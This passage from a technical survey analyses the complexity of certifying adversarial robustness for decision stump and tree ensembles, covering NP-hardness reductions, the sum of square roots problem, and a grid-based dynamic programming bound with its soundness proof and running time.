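Raising the distances to the power p gives the same weights in every column, so for each p, B and C together fit the budget but A and B do not. The construction fails under l_0 because crossing a stump's threshold adds 1 to the perturbation's size wherever the threshold lies, so distances cannot represent weights. It also fails under l_infinity, where the distances are not summed.

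*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) also uses Knapsack to prove that a robustness certification problem is NP-complete, for classifiers that compare an input with stored prototypes.

### Repairing the inequalities

The second direction of the printed proof does not quite work. One counterexample is a knapsack instance with a single item of weight 1 and value 1, a weight limit of 1 and a target of 1. The item fits and reaches the target, so the answer is yes. The stump outputs 1 up to x + 1 and 0 beyond it, and the radius is 1. The attacker can move the feature to x + 1 but not beyond, so the output stays at 1. Even with a slightly larger radius, the score would only fall to 0, and the proof requires it to be below 0.

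Changing conventions can fix both faults. Under Wang and colleagues' own definition of a stump, a value equal to the threshold has crossed it, so the indicator should read "≥". If a score of 0 counts as a changed class, as it does for Andriushchenko and Hein, reaching 0 is enough.

A better repair works under any convention. The numbers in the knapsack problem are whole, so one can move the budget and the starting score half a unit away from them:

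ε^p = C + 1/2 and F(x) = D − 1/2.

A set that weighs at most C now falls at least half a unit under the budget, which leaves the attacker room to step slightly past each threshold. A heavier set weighs at least C + 1 and exceeds the budget by at least half a unit. Once the attacker has crossed the thresholds for a set, the score is at most −1/2 if the set's value is D or more, and at least 1/2 if its value is less.

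In the example, the budget becomes 8.5 and the starting score 7.5. Crossing A leaves a score of 0.5, while crossing B and C costs 8 and brings the score to −2.5. Crossing A and B would cost 9, which exceeds the budget. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* obtains a similar margin in its reduction from the subset-sum problem by placing the input slightly closer to the thresholds.

### Thresholds with infinitely many digits

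A reduction must produce its output in polynomial time, but for p = 2, the threshold for an item of weight 5 is at distance √5, which has infinitely many digits. Wang and colleagues do not mention this in their proof, but the half-unit margin leaves enough room to round the thresholds.

The reduction replaces each distance w_i^(1/p) with a rounded number a_i whose p-th power is within 1/(8T) of w_i, so the sum of a_i^p over any set differs from the set's weight by at most 1/8. It also rounds the radius ε so that ε^p is within 1/8 of C + 1/2, which puts ε^p between C + 3/8 and C + 5/8. A set that weighs at most C has a sum of at most C + 1/8, which is below ε^p. A set that weighs C + 1 or more has a sum of at least C + 7/8, which is above ε^p.

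It remains to count the digits. Let W be the largest weight, and suppose p is at least 1. An error of e, at most 1, in a distance changes its p-th power by at most

p · 2^(p−1) · W · e.

Keeping this below 1/(8T) takes about p + 2 + log₂ p + log₂ T + log₂ W binary digits after the point. The radius takes a similar number, with C in place of W. For p below 1, rounding the distance up by e changes its p-th power by at most e, so about 3 + log₂ T digits after the point suffice. The part before the point is longer, at about (log₂ W)/p digits. In both cases, the number of digits is polynomial in the length of the knapsack problem as long as p is fixed. If p were part of the input, its value could be exponential in the number of digits used to write it, and the argument would fail.

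In the example with p = 2, two decimal places are enough. The distances become 2.24, 2 and 2, with squares 5.02, 4 and 4, and the radius becomes 2.9, with square 8.41. B and C still fit together, and A and B still do not. Dividing the distances and the radius by the same power of ten would also bring every feature into the range from 0 to 1 without changing any answer. With these repairs, the decision question for stump ensembles is NP-hard for every fixed fraction or whole number p above 0.

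### Membership in NP

Wang and colleagues prove only that the problem is NP-hard, and an NP-complete problem must also belong to NP. For whole-number p, membership is easy to show. The certificate lists, for each feature, the interval between thresholds that contains its perturbed value. A computer sums the intervals' values to get the score, then raises the distance from each feature's original value to its interval to the power p and compares the total with ε^p. If some feature has to fall below a threshold, the total must be strictly smaller than ε^p. The pth power of an n-digit number has at most about pn digits, so these steps take polynomial time for fixed p. The problem is therefore NP-complete for every positive whole number p.

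For fractional p, the difficulty is comparing the total with the budget. If p is 1/2, the radius is 36, and the two gaps are 2 and 21, the perturbation is allowed when √2 + √21 is at most 6. Rounding each root to one decimal gives 1.4 + 4.6 = 6, which is too coarse to decide. Three decimals give 5.997, with an error of at most 0.001, so the perturbation is allowed. With more features, the total can come closer to the budget, and nobody has proved that a polynomial number of decimals is always enough.

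This is the sum of square roots problem: given positive whole numbers a_1, …, a_k and K, decide whether √a_1 + … + √a_k ≤ K. Balaji and Datta (2023), in *USSR is in P/poly*, trace it to a 1976 paper by Garey, Graham and Johnson on the travelling salesman problem in the plane. Because the length of a tour is a sum of square roots, Garey, Graham and Johnson could not show that deciding whether a short tour exists is in NP.

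The obstacle is how small a nonzero difference between the two sides can be. Eisenbrand, Haeberle and Singer (2023), in *An improved bound on sums of square roots via the subspace theorem*, cite the best general lower bound. If n terms of size at most M do not cancel exactly, their sum differs from 0 by at least

(nM)^−(2^n − 1).

For 21 terms of size at most 100, relying on this bound means computing about seven million decimal places, and each further term roughly doubles that number. Such precision is probably unnecessary. Eisenbrand and colleagues note that no experiment has found differences anywhere near as small as the bound allows. Balaji and Datta report that in practice a number of digits roughly proportional to the size of the problem is enough. They also show that when none of the k numbers exceeds k, a polynomial amount of precomputed information for each k is enough to decide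 every case in polynomial time. According to *On comparing sums of square roots of small integers*, a polynomial-time algorithm exists when the number of roots is fixed.

Exact ties are easy to recognise because, as Elder (2026) explains in *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility*, square roots of positive whole numbers add up to a whole number only if each number is a perfect square. When the sum and the whole number differ, Elder calls deciding which is larger "a longstanding open problem".

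Any algorithm that verifies stumps under l_1/2 perturbations can also solve the sum of square roots problem, which is to decide whether √a_1 + … + √a_k ≤ K for given a_1, …, a_k and K. To see this, build k stumps on separate features, with the input at 0, the thresholds at a_1, …, a_k and the radius at K². Let the score start at k − 1/2 and fall by 1 at each crossing. The class then changes only if the attacker crosses every threshold, which the radius allows exactly when √a_1 + … + √a_k ≤ K. A proof that the l_1/2 question is in NP would therefore show that the sum of square roots problem is in NP too, which nobody has proved.

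Wang and colleagues state that verifying the robustness of stump ensembles is NP-complete for every finite p above 0. For p = 1/2, with thresholds and the radius given as exact fractions, only NP-hardness is firmly established.

Recent work has not changed this. Meiburg (2026), in *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, claims that a polynomial-time machine with random bits and an oracle that compares numbers of solutions could solve the sum of square roots problem. ChatGPT wrote almost all of that preprint, and researchers are still working through the proof. Even if the proof is correct, it would not place the problem in P or NP, as *Convexity is overrated* (2026) points out.

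Other fractions lead to similar comparisons. For p = 3/2, a gap a contributes √(a³), so the check again compares sums of square roots. For p = 1/3, it compares sums of cube roots. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, meet the same obstacle in decision-making under uncertain probabilities. They announce that, for whole p above 1, comparing sums of numbers raised to the power 1/p is equivalent to comparing sums with the exponent (p − 1)/p. For p = 3, this would make sums with the exponent 2/3, which arise under l_2/3, exactly as hard to compare as sums of cube roots.

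The doubt about membership in NP disappears if the input lists the p-th powers of the distances and the radius as fractions, instead of the distances and the radius themselves. Checking a certificate then only takes addition, whatever p is. The doubt also disappears if no sum of the distances' p-th powers comes extremely close to the p-th power of the radius. The ensembles from the repaired reduction have this property, since the two always differ by at least 1/4, so a few digits are enough to check a certificate. Deciding robustness for these ensembles is still NP-hard, because the hardness comes from the choice of thresholds and not from extremely close comparisons.

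### Hardness that comes from long numbers

The reduction produces hard ensembles only from hard knapsack problems, in which both the weights and the values must have many digits. If either are small whole numbers, dynamic programming can solve the problem with a table of moderate size.

If an image's pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and must remain whole numbers after perturbation, an l_1 radius of 1 on the scale from 0 to 1 allows a total change of 255 units. Every crossing uses a whole number of units, so for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image the knapsack table has 784 rows and 256 columns, or about 200,000 entries. Under l_2 with radius 1, the changes are squared and the limit is 255², so the table grows to about 51 million entries, which a computer can still fill. Under l_3 it would have 13 billion. The dynamic programming algorithm that Wang and colleagues use for verification is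 based on the same idea.

Small leaf values also make verification easier. Suppose the stumps decide by majority vote, so that each outputs +1 or −1. Any attack then lowers the score by a whole number no larger than 2T. An algorithm can go through the features one at a time and record in a table the smallest perturbation that achieves each possible total. The table has at most 2T + 1 columns, however many digits the thresholds have, so for whole-number p this gives an exact polynomial-time algorithm for voting stumps. If every stump also has its own feature, the attacker can cross the nearest useful thresholds first, because each crossing lowers the score by 2. The NP-hardness therefore depends on leaf values that vary widely and need many digits, as well as on finely placed thresholds.

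Boosted stumps usually have such leaf values, and their thresholds can fall anywhere. But the extra digits matter only when some set of crossings almost exactly uses up the budget or brings the score almost exactly to 0. Rounding every cost down by at most ν lowers the total over d features by at most dν. A verifier that solves the rounded problem exactly never misses a class-changing perturbation, and it can wrongly reject a robust input only if raising the budget from ε^p to ε^p + dν would allow the class to change.

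Few real inputs seem to be such close cases. Wang and colleagues compared a rounding method with an exact solver for l_1 on ensembles of 20 stumps. On five datasets, the verified error from rounding was at most 0.1 percentage points above the exact figure.

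## A sound bound for stump ensembles by dynamic programming

Verifying stump ensembles is hard because the numbers involved can be long, so rounding them can make a verifier faster. Wang and colleagues do this with a dynamic programming table modelled on the one for knapsack. Their method computes a lower bound on the score over all allowed perturbations. If the bound is above 0, the model is robust at the input. Otherwise, robustness at that input remains undecided.

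The derivation below assumes an input of the positive class.

### The exact recursion

Let E = ε^p be the budget. For each feature j, let h_j(c) be the lowest value that g_j can take when feature j uses at most c of the budget:

h_j(c) = min g_j(x_j + δ_j) over all δ_j with |δ_j|^p ≤ c.

Let S_j(c) be the lowest value of g_1 + … + g_j that an attacker can produce by changing the first j features with a total budget of c. With no features the sum is 0, so S_0(c) = 0. To include feature j + 1, the attacker gives it some part s of the budget and leaves the rest to the earlier features. The best split gives

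S_(j+1)(c) = min over 0 ≤ s ≤ c of [S_j(c − s) + h_(j+1)(s)].

After the last feature, S_d(E) is the exact lowest score. The recursion works because earlier features affect later ones only through the remaining budget.

In the running example under l_1, the first two features give these values:

| Budget c | S_1 (A only) | S_2 (A and B) |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.4 to below 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
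| 0.5 to below 0.9 | −3 | −1 |
| 0.9 or more | −3 | −6 |

Suppose the radius is 0.7. If the attacker doesn't cross C's threshold, the score is S_2(0.7) + 2 = 1. Crossing it uses 0.4 of the radius and leaves 0.3 for A and B, so the score is S_2(0.3) − 3 = 3. The minimum is 1, so the model is robust.

Wang and colleagues write the recursion with ε in place of E, so a change of δ in one feature leaves ε − δ for the others. This is correct for l_1. For p above 1, it subtracts too much from the attacker's budget and can produce false certificates. For example, at an l_2 radius of 0.6, moving B by 0.4 would leave 0.2, too little to cross C, and the recursion would give a lowest score of 1. The two moves actually use 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 of a budget of 0.36 and bring the score to −2. For p below 1, subtracting distances is sound but gives a looser bound than necessary. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*,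 which uses a similar table for a restricted class of tree ensembles, subtracts p-th powers.

### Rounding the budget to a grid

Because c can be any real number, a program cannot store S_j(c) for every c. It could store just the budgets at which S_j drops, but their number can double with each new feature. Wang and colleagues instead divide the budget into steps of width ν, which they call the precision.

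Let P be the smallest whole number with Pν > E. The table has P columns, and its entries follow the rule

G_(j+1)(a) = min over b = 1, …, a of [G_j(a − b + 1) + h_(j+1)(bν)],

with G_0(a) = 0 for every column a. The result is G_d(P).

The "+1" makes the bound sound. A feature may move as far as b steps of the budget allow, but the program subtracts only b − 1 steps from the remaining budget, leaving up to one step per feature uncounted. The column number starts at P and never falls below 1, so the program can subtract at most P − 1 steps across all features.

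For p other than 1, the steps divide the p-th power of the distance. With ν = 0.01, the free step lets every feature move by up to 0.1 under l_2, because 0.1² = 0.01, but by only 0.01 under l_1.

### Why the result is never too high

Take any allowed perturbation δ, and let s_j = |δ_j|^p be the amount of budget that feature j uses. Let b_j − 1 be the number of whole steps in s_j, so that

(b_j − 1)ν ≤ s_j < b_jν.

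Since s_j is below b_jν, the table allows feature j to move at least as far as δ_j, so h_j(b_jν) is at most g_j(x_j + δ_j). The steps counted against the limit have total width at most s_1 + … + s_d ≤ E, so there are at most P − 1 of them, the largest number of whole steps that fits into E.

The choices b_1, …, b_d are therefore among those that the table compares, so

G_d(P) ≤ h_1(b_1ν) + … + h_d(b_dν) ≤ F(x + δ).

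This holds for every allowed perturbation, including the one with the lowest score. If G_d(P) is above 0, no allowed perturbation changes the class.

The proof fails if the program rounds in the other direction, subtracting all b steps instead of b − 1. With ν = 0.3, crossing any threshold in the running example would then take two steps, because 0.4 and 0.5 lie between 0.3 and 0.6. An l_1 radius of 0.8 rounds up to a budget of three steps, which is enough for only one crossing. The program would report a lowest score of 1 and certify the input, although crossing B and C uses exactly 0.8 and brings the score to −2.

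A finer grid makes this mistake rarer but does not rule it out. With ν = 0.03, B and C take 14 steps each, 28 in total, but the budget of 0.8 rounds up to only 27.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* also rounds in the attacker's favour. It rounds the p-th powers of the distances down and the budget up, so it may raise false alarms but misses no attack. Rounding the budget down to a whole number of steps would be just as safe, because the rounded powers add up to a whole number of steps, and any whole number that is at most E/ν is also at most E/ν rounded down.

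### How much the grid can lose

Suppose the lowest entry comes from choices in which k features move. A moving feature uses at most b_jν of the budget, which is at most one step more than the program charges for it. A feature that does not move uses nothing. The real cost of these moves is therefore at most

(P − 1)ν + kν ≤ E + kν.

Let n be the number of features that at least one stump tests. No other feature has any reason to move, so k is at most n. Together with the soundness proof, this gives

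lowest score with budget E + nν ≤ G_d(P) ≤ lowest score with budget E.

The method thus certifies every input that would still be robust if the budget were larger by nν.

The possible loss depends on n, which counts only the features the ensemble uses. Wang and colleagues verify ensembles of 20 stumps on MNIST images with an l_1 radius of 0.3 and ν = 0.005. The 20 stumps test at most 20 pixels, so the loss is at most 0.1, and the method certifies every image whose r* is above 0.4. Counting all 784 pixels would give a possible loss of 3.92, thirteen times the radius. If only one pixel moves in the worst case that the table finds, the loss is at most 0.005.

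### The running example on three grids

At an l_1 radius of 0.7, the exact lowest score in the running example is 1. The table shows how many steps the program counts for crossing each threshold on three grids. At ν = 0.1, for instance, A needs five steps, but the program counts four.

| ν | Charge for A | Charge for B or C | Steps available | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 3 | 7 | −4 |
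| 0.05 | 9 | 7 | 14 | −2 |
| 0.02 | 24 | 19 | 35 | 1 |

On the coarsest grid, A and B together fit into the seven steps, although their true total is 0.9. On the middle grid, B and C are the only pair that fits, with a true total of 0.8. Each total exceeds the budget by exactly two steps of its grid, the most that the error bound allows when two features move. With ν = 0.02, no pair fits, and the program certifies the input.

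The l_infinity relaxation, which lets every feature move by the full radius, is a simpler sound bound. Here it gives −9, because all three features cross their thresholds. Allowing partial crossings, as in the previous section, gives 8 − 7 − 2.5 = −1.5. This is better than the bound from the grid with ν = 0.05, but it still does not certify the input.

The last column of the grid extends slightly past the budget E, so a feature might cross a threshold that requires more than E. Replacing h_j(bν) with h_j(E) whenever bν exceeds E prevents this and ensures that the grid's bound is never lower than the l_infinity relaxation's.

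### Moves of exactly b steps

The calculation above lets a feature use at most b steps. Wang and colleagues define the inner minimum with a strict inequality, so a feature must use less than b steps. The soundness proof also covers their version, because b_j in that proof satisfies s_j < b_jν.

The strict version is more accurate when distances fall exactly on the grid. With ν = 0.1, crossing A takes exactly five steps, which is not below five, so the feature needs b = 6 and the program counts five steps for it. The program counts four steps each for B and C, so no pair fits into seven steps, and the coarsest grid already gives the exact score of 1.

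In the exact recursion, however, the strict inequality would miss a perturbation that uses the whole budget, such as crossing B and C at a radius of 0.8.

The strict version also has no margin for floating-point error. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.7 divided by 0.1 is slightly below 7, so a program that rounds the result down gets six steps instead of seven. With thresholds at distances 0.2 and 0.5, it would count these as two and five steps, rule out an attacker crossing both, and might issue a false certificate. An implementation should store distances and budgets as whole numbers of steps, or add one spare step to the budget.

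### Running time

Wang and colleagues state a running time of O(Pd + T) per input. A direct implementation takes longer. Each table entry requires a minimum over up to P values of b, so filling the table takes about P²/2 operations per feature and O(dP²) in total.

This minimum has the form of a (min,+)-convolution, which combines two sequences by computing, for each k, the smallest sum a_i + b_(k−i). Cygan, Mucha and colleagues (2017), in *On problems equivalent to (min,+)-convolution*, note that computing it directly takes O(n²) steps and that no known algorithm improves on the exponent 2 in general. They also prove that (min,+)-convolution is equivalent to several variants of knapsack. For a knapsack problem with n arbitrary value functions and weight limit W, Gribanov, Shumilov and Malyshev (2022), in *Structured (min, +)-Convolution And Its Applications*, give O(n·W²) as the best known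 time.

Stumps are easier because h_j is a step function. If m stumps test feature j, then h_j takes at most m + 1 different values. For each value, the program only has to try the smallest b that reaches it, since a larger b uses more of the budget for the same result. Each entry therefore takes at most m + 1 comparisons, and the whole table takes at most P(d + T). Wang and colleagues mention this shortcut when they use the table for training. Gribanov and colleagues obtain the same kind of saving for functions with q linear pieces, reducing the time to about q·n·W, apart from logarithmic factors.

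If there are no more stumps than features, P(d + T) is at most 2Pd, which is consistent with the stated O(Pd + T). The stated bound is too low when many stumps share a few features. With 1,000 stumps on 8 features and P = 251, the shortcut needs up to 253,000 comparisons, while Pd + T is about 3,000.

Skipping features that no stump uses saves more time. For 20 stumps on MNIST with P = 61, the direct method over all 784 pixels takes about 1.5 million operations. With both shortcuts, it takes at most 2,440 comparisons.

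The program computes each row of the table from only the previous one. Gribanov and colleagues note that for tables of this kind one row is enough to find the optimal value, but recovering the solution takes either more memory or a more elaborate method. To recover which thresholds the attacker crossed, a verifier can store the chosen b for every entry.

### Comparison with an exact solver

Wang and colleagues compared the method with a mixed-integer solver, which is exact but can take exponential time. They used ensembles of 20 stumps trained for robustness against l_infinity perturbations. The table also lists the exact l_infinity error they report for ensembles of the same size, trained the same way, at the same radius.

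| Dataset | Radius | ν | Exact l_1 error | Grid l_1 error | l_infinity error | Exact time | Grid time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 0.01 | 10.94% | 10.94% | 10.94% | 30 ms | 0.25 ms |
| diabetes | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 35.06% | 35.06% | 35.06% | 17 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 0.1 | 0.005 | 10.45% | 10.55% | 11.35% | 105 ms | 1.3 ms |
| MNIST 1 vs. 5 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 3.30% | 3.35% | 4.09% | 110 ms | 1.3 ms |
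| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 9.64% | 9.69% | 8.63% | 99 ms | 1.2 ms |

The radii are the l_infinity radii from training, which were evidently also used as l_1 radii. For four of the five datasets, the exact errors also appear elsewhere in the paper next to l_1 radii of this size.

The grid loosens the bound very little. On the three image test sets, which have about 2,000 images each, the bound differs from the exact error by one image on each MNIST task and two on Fashion-MNIST. The reported speedups range from 40 to 120 times, although the text of the paper gives 50 to 100. The timings date from 2020, so these ratios are more informative than the absolute times.

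The error bound would allow a much larger loss. On Fashion-MNIST, 20 features and ν = 0.005 could add 0.1 to a budget of 0.1, doubling the radius. The actual loss is probably so small because of where the thresholds lie. Andriushchenko and Hein found that their robust training for MNIST 2 vs. 6 places almost all thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, while more than 80% of MNIST pixels are either 0 or 1. Their result is for deeper trees, but the stumps come from the same kind of training. If the stumps' thresholds lie in the same range, crossing one usually uses at least 0.3, which is the whole budget. The attacker can then cross only one threshold at a time, so the loss from the grid is one step instead of 20.

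This also makes the experiment an easy test. On the breast-cancer and diabetes data, the l_infinity relaxation has the same error as the exact l_1 solver, so it certifies just as many inputs without a dynamic programming table. The grid improves on the relaxation by 0.8 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and about 0.7 on MNIST 1 vs. 5.

The figures for MNIST 2 vs. 6 cannot all refer to the same model and radius, because at equal radii the l_infinity error cannot be lower than the exact l_1 error.

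The grid should help most at larger radii, such as an l_1 radius of 1 on MNIST, where the l_infinity relaxation is useless. Wang and colleagues also test ensembles of 40 stumps at this radius, but report errors only from the exact solver. For those ensembles, the error bound guarantees that a grid with ν = 0.005 certifies every image whose r* is above 1.2.

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* describes the grid method as fast but incomplete and reports stronger certificates for its own models. On MNIST 2 vs. 6 at an l_1 radius of 1, it certifies 94.1% of the test images, against 66.5% for Wang and colleagues. The gap reflects different models and a different kind of certificate. Rounding on the grid does not contribute to it, because the 66.5% is based on the exact solver.

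### Rounding the leaf values instead

A verifier can also round the falls in the score and keep the distances exact. It then uses the same kind of table as for voting stumps, with the smallest distance that produces each possible total fall. In the running example under l_1, the entries are 0.4 for a fall of 5, 0.5 for 7, 0.8 for 10, 0.9 for 12 and 1.3 for 17. Changing the class takes a fall of at least 8, so the table gives r* = 0.8 without a separate run for each radius.

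If the leaf values are not whole numbers, the program rounds each fall up to a multiple of some width μ. This overestimates the attacker's total by at most μ per moving feature, so the bound remains sound and the loss in the score is at most nμ. Rounding the falls works well when the leaf values are coarse and the thresholds are finely spaced, while rounding the distances is better in the opposite case.

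*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* builds a related table, in which each entry holds the probability of a total score when random noise changes the input. It rounds the leaf values while constructing the model, typically to a grid of 100 values, so the table describes that model exactly. The "smoothed" classifier predicts the most likely class under this noise, and that class's probability determines the certified radius. Certifying about 2,000 MNIST 2 vs. 6 images with more than 500 stumps takes about 1.2 seconds in total, but the certificates apply to the smoothed classifier, not the original ensemble.

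Knapsack research has produced faster methods for both kinds of rounding. *Weakly Approximating Knapsack in Subquadratic Time* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best algorithms take about n + 1/η² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, if they may either exceed the weight limit or fall short of the best value by a factor of 1 + η, but not both. This is essentially optimal unless someone finds a much faster algorithm for (min,+)-convolution. If both may be off by this factor, the paper's new algorithm needs only about n + (1/η)^(7/4) steps.

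These algorithms apply directly to ensembles in which each stump has its own feature. To guarantee a loss of at most a fraction η of the budget, the simple grid needs n/η columns and about n²/η steps. With 20 stumps and η = 1%, that is 40,000 steps compared with about 10,000, but constants and logarithmic factors could easily reverse this difference. With 1,000 stumps, it would be 100 million compared with about 11,000. The algorithm with 7/4 in the exponent is randomised and succeeds only with high probability, so a certificate based on it would have a small risk of being wrong.

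### Choosing and refining the precision

The error bound gives a safe starting point. To certify every input that is robust at a radius larger than ε by a fraction ρ, it is enough to choose ν slightly below

E · ((1 + ρ)^p − 1) / n.

For 20 features and ρ = 1%, this takes about 2,000 columns under l_1, 1,000 under l_2 and 4,000 under l_1/2. The number of columns does not depend on ε, because ν shrinks with the budget. A value of ν that suits one radius or norm can therefore be far too coarse for another. Accordingly, the published diabetes experiment has the smallest radius and by far the finest grid.

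Most inputs do not need this much precision, so a verifier can start with the l_infinity relaxation, then try a coarse grid, and halve ν only for the inputs that remain undecided. Each halving doubles the number of columns, so all the runs together take less than about twice the time of the last one.

Halving ν never lowers the bound, because any set of moves that fits into the finer grid also fits into the coarser one. Other reductions can lower it. In the running example at radius 0.7, the strict version gives the exact score of 1 with ν = 0.1. With ν = 0.07, B and C take five steps each, so both fit into the ten steps available and the bound falls to −2.

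When the result is 0 or below, the verifier should recover the moves that produced it and compute the exact l_p norm of the combined perturbation. If the norm is within the radius, this is a valid perturbation that changes the class, and no further refinement is necessary. The norm must be strictly less than the radius if a feature has to fall below its threshold. In the running example at radius 0.8, the version that includes moves of exactly b steps returns −4 for ν = 0.1 and ν = 0.05, but from a pair of moves whose norm is 0.9. With ν = 0.025, it returns −2 from B and C, whose norm is exactly 0.8, so the model is not robust.

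For whole-number p, repeated halving with exact arithmetic eventually decides every input except ties where such a falling feature would need exactly the whole budget. The method is only pseudo-polynomial, so this does not contradict NP-completeness. A verifier can limit the number of halvings and pass the undecided inputs to an exact solver.

For images whose pixels must stay whole numbers, the strict version is exact under l_1 if it uses a grid with ν = 1/255 and integer arithmetic. At a radius of 0.3, the table then needs 77 columns, compared with 61 in the published MNIST experiment. Under l_2, exactness would require ν = 1/255² and 5,853 columns.

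For other data, *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* recommends rounding the features during preprocessing, so that multiplying by a small power of ten turns all costs into whole numbers. The power needed grows with p. If features and thresholds have two decimals, the costs have two decimals under l_1, four under l_2 and six under l_3. At a radius of 1, an exact table would need about 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 columns, respectively.

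## Why tree ensembles are hard in every norm

In a stump ensemble, the features interact only through the perturbation budget. A deeper tree tests several features on the way to a leaf, and other trees test some of the same features. The attacker needs a single input that reaches the chosen leaf in every tree, but those leaves can require conflicting feature values, as in the three-tree vote from Calzavara and colleagues.

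Four trees of depth two, each testing features 1 and 2 at a threshold of 0.5, show how much this matters:

| Tree | Votes −1 if feature 1 is | and feature 2 is | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | low | +1 |
| 2 | low | high | +1 |
| 3 | high | low | +1 |
| 4 | high | high | +1 |

Suppose the ensemble also contains three trees that always vote −1. On every input, exactly one of the four original trees votes −1 and the other three vote +1, so the score is 3 − 1 − 3 = −1 and no perturbation changes the class. A verifier that takes the worst case of each tree separately gets 4 − 3 = 1 and cannot certify anything. Examining three trees at a time would not reveal the conflict either, because any three of the four can vote +1 together.

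### A logical formula as a tree ensemble

Kantchelian and colleagues prove hardness by a reduction from 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

The reduction gives each variable one feature, which stands for "true" from 0.5 upwards and for "false" below. Each of the m clauses becomes one tree of depth three. For the clause "y_1 or not y_2 or y_3", the tree works as follows:

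1. If feature 1 is at least 0.5, the clause is true and the tree outputs 1.
2. Otherwise the tree tests feature 2, and outputs 1 if it is below 0.5.
3. Otherwise it tests feature 3, and outputs 1 if it is at least 0.5.
4. The only remaining leaf is the one where the clause is false. Its value is −m.

Each true clause adds 1 to the score, and each false clause subtracts m. If an assignment makes all m clauses true, the score is m. If any clause is false, the score is at most (m − 1) − m = −1. The score is therefore positive for some input exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

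The question also belongs to NP, with the input itself as the certificate.

### Why the choice of norm does not help

The reduction so far concerns only whether any input has a positive score, and it involves no starting input, radius or norm. Kantchelian and colleagues conclude that finding the nearest input of the other class is hard under any distance measure, because it requires finding an input of that class.

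To turn this into the decision question, place the starting input at 0.5 − η in every feature, for some small η. This is the assignment that makes every variable false. If it happens to satisfy the formula, the reduction already knows the answer and can output any ensemble that is not robust. Otherwise the starting score is negative. An attacker can make any set of variables true by raising their features by η, so with d variables the following radii are enough to reach every assignment:

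| Norm | Radius |
|---|---|
| l_0 | d |
| l_p, finite p above 0 | η · d^(1/p), rounded up if necessary |
| l_infinity | η |

At these radii, a perturbation can change the predicted class exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Since η can be arbitrarily small, limiting the perturbations to tiny ones does not make the problem easier under l_infinity or under l_p for any finite p.

Tree ensembles are hard to verify even when the attacker has no perturbation budget. Stump ensembles are hard to verify under finite p only because of the budget. Without it, finding an input of the other class is easy in every norm, because it is enough to choose the interval with the lowest value for each feature.

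The knapsack reduction needs numbers with many digits, and dynamic programming is efficient when the numbers are short. The 3-SAT reduction, however, uses only short numbers, since all thresholds are equal and the leaf values are 1 and −m. A pseudo-polynomial algorithm would therefore solve these instances in polynomial time, so none exists for tree ensembles unless P = NP.

For fractional p, the problem is NP-hard because every stump ensemble is also a tree ensemble, but as in the stump case, nobody has shown that it belongs to NP.

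### Depth two is already enough

Wang and colleagues state that verification is NP-complete for several trees of depth two or more, citing a proof by Kantchelian and colleagues that uses trees of depth three. The statement is right, but depth two needs a different argument, because shortening the clauses in that proof to two variables gives 2-SAT, which is solvable in polynomial time.

Counting true clauses is harder than asking for all of them. In MAX-2-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, the clauses have two variables each and the question is whether some assignment makes at least k of the m clauses true. Each clause becomes a tree of depth two that votes +1 if the clause is true and −1 if it is false. An assignment that makes s clauses true gets

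s − (m − s) = 2s − m

from these trees. Now add constant trees whose votes sum to m − 2k + 1, all of them +1 or all of them −1 as the sign requires. The score becomes 2s − 2k + 1, which is at least 1 if s ≥ k and at most −1 otherwise. The same starting input and radii as before complete the reduction.

The four trees at the start of this section come from this construction, with the four possible clauses on two variables and k = 4. Every assignment makes exactly three of the clauses true, so none meets the target of four.

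All leaves in this reduction have the value +1 or −1, so even majority-vote forests of depth two are hard to verify. Voting stumps, by contrast, can be verified exactly in polynomial time when p is a whole number.

Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, prove a closely related result by a different method. They start from the problem of finding a clique of k vertices in a graph with n vertices, in a version where the vertices are also coloured. Each vertex has a binary feature for whether the input selects it. For every pair of vertices without an edge, the ensemble contains n copies of a small model that votes against the input if it selects both. Every vertex also has a model that votes for the input if it selects that vertex. Constant negative votes ensure that the input wins the majority only if it selects a clique of at least k vertices. Selecting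 even one pair without an edge loses n votes, which selecting more vertices can never make up for. No model in this ensemble uses more than two features.

The number of features each tree tests matters more than its depth. A tree of any depth that tests only one feature is a step function of that feature. An ensemble of such trees is a sum of single-feature functions, just like an ensemble of stumps, so the l_0 and l_infinity algorithms still work. Trees that combine two features are enough to prevent this decomposition.

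| Ensemble | l_0 and l_infinity | Whole-number p, voting | Whole-number p, any leaf values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth one | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Depth two or more | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Under l_0, the problem is easier when the number k of features that may change is small and fixed. Ordyniak and colleagues note that for yes-or-no features, a verifier can try flipping every set of at most k features. With 784 black-and-white pixels, this takes about 308,000 trials for k = 2, but about 2.4 trillion for k = 5. For other features, the verifier would also have to try every interval between thresholds.

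Ordyniak and colleagues show that the l_0 question is W[1]-hard in k, even when every tree has constant size. Their proof uses the clique reduction, which turns a clique of k vertices into a change of k features. Parameterised complexity uses the name FPT for the class of problems that can be solved in time such as 2^k · n², where the exponent of n does not depend on k, as it does in n^k. A W[1]-hard problem has no such algorithm unless FPT = W[1], which complexity theorists do not expect.

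### Reachable combinations as cliques

The reductions show that some ensembles are hard, but they give no method for verifying a particular one. Chen and colleagues provide an exact method by translating the l_infinity question into a graph. For an ensemble of K trees:

- The nodes are the leaves of all the trees, except those whose boxes do not meet the l_infinity ball around the input.
- An edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap.

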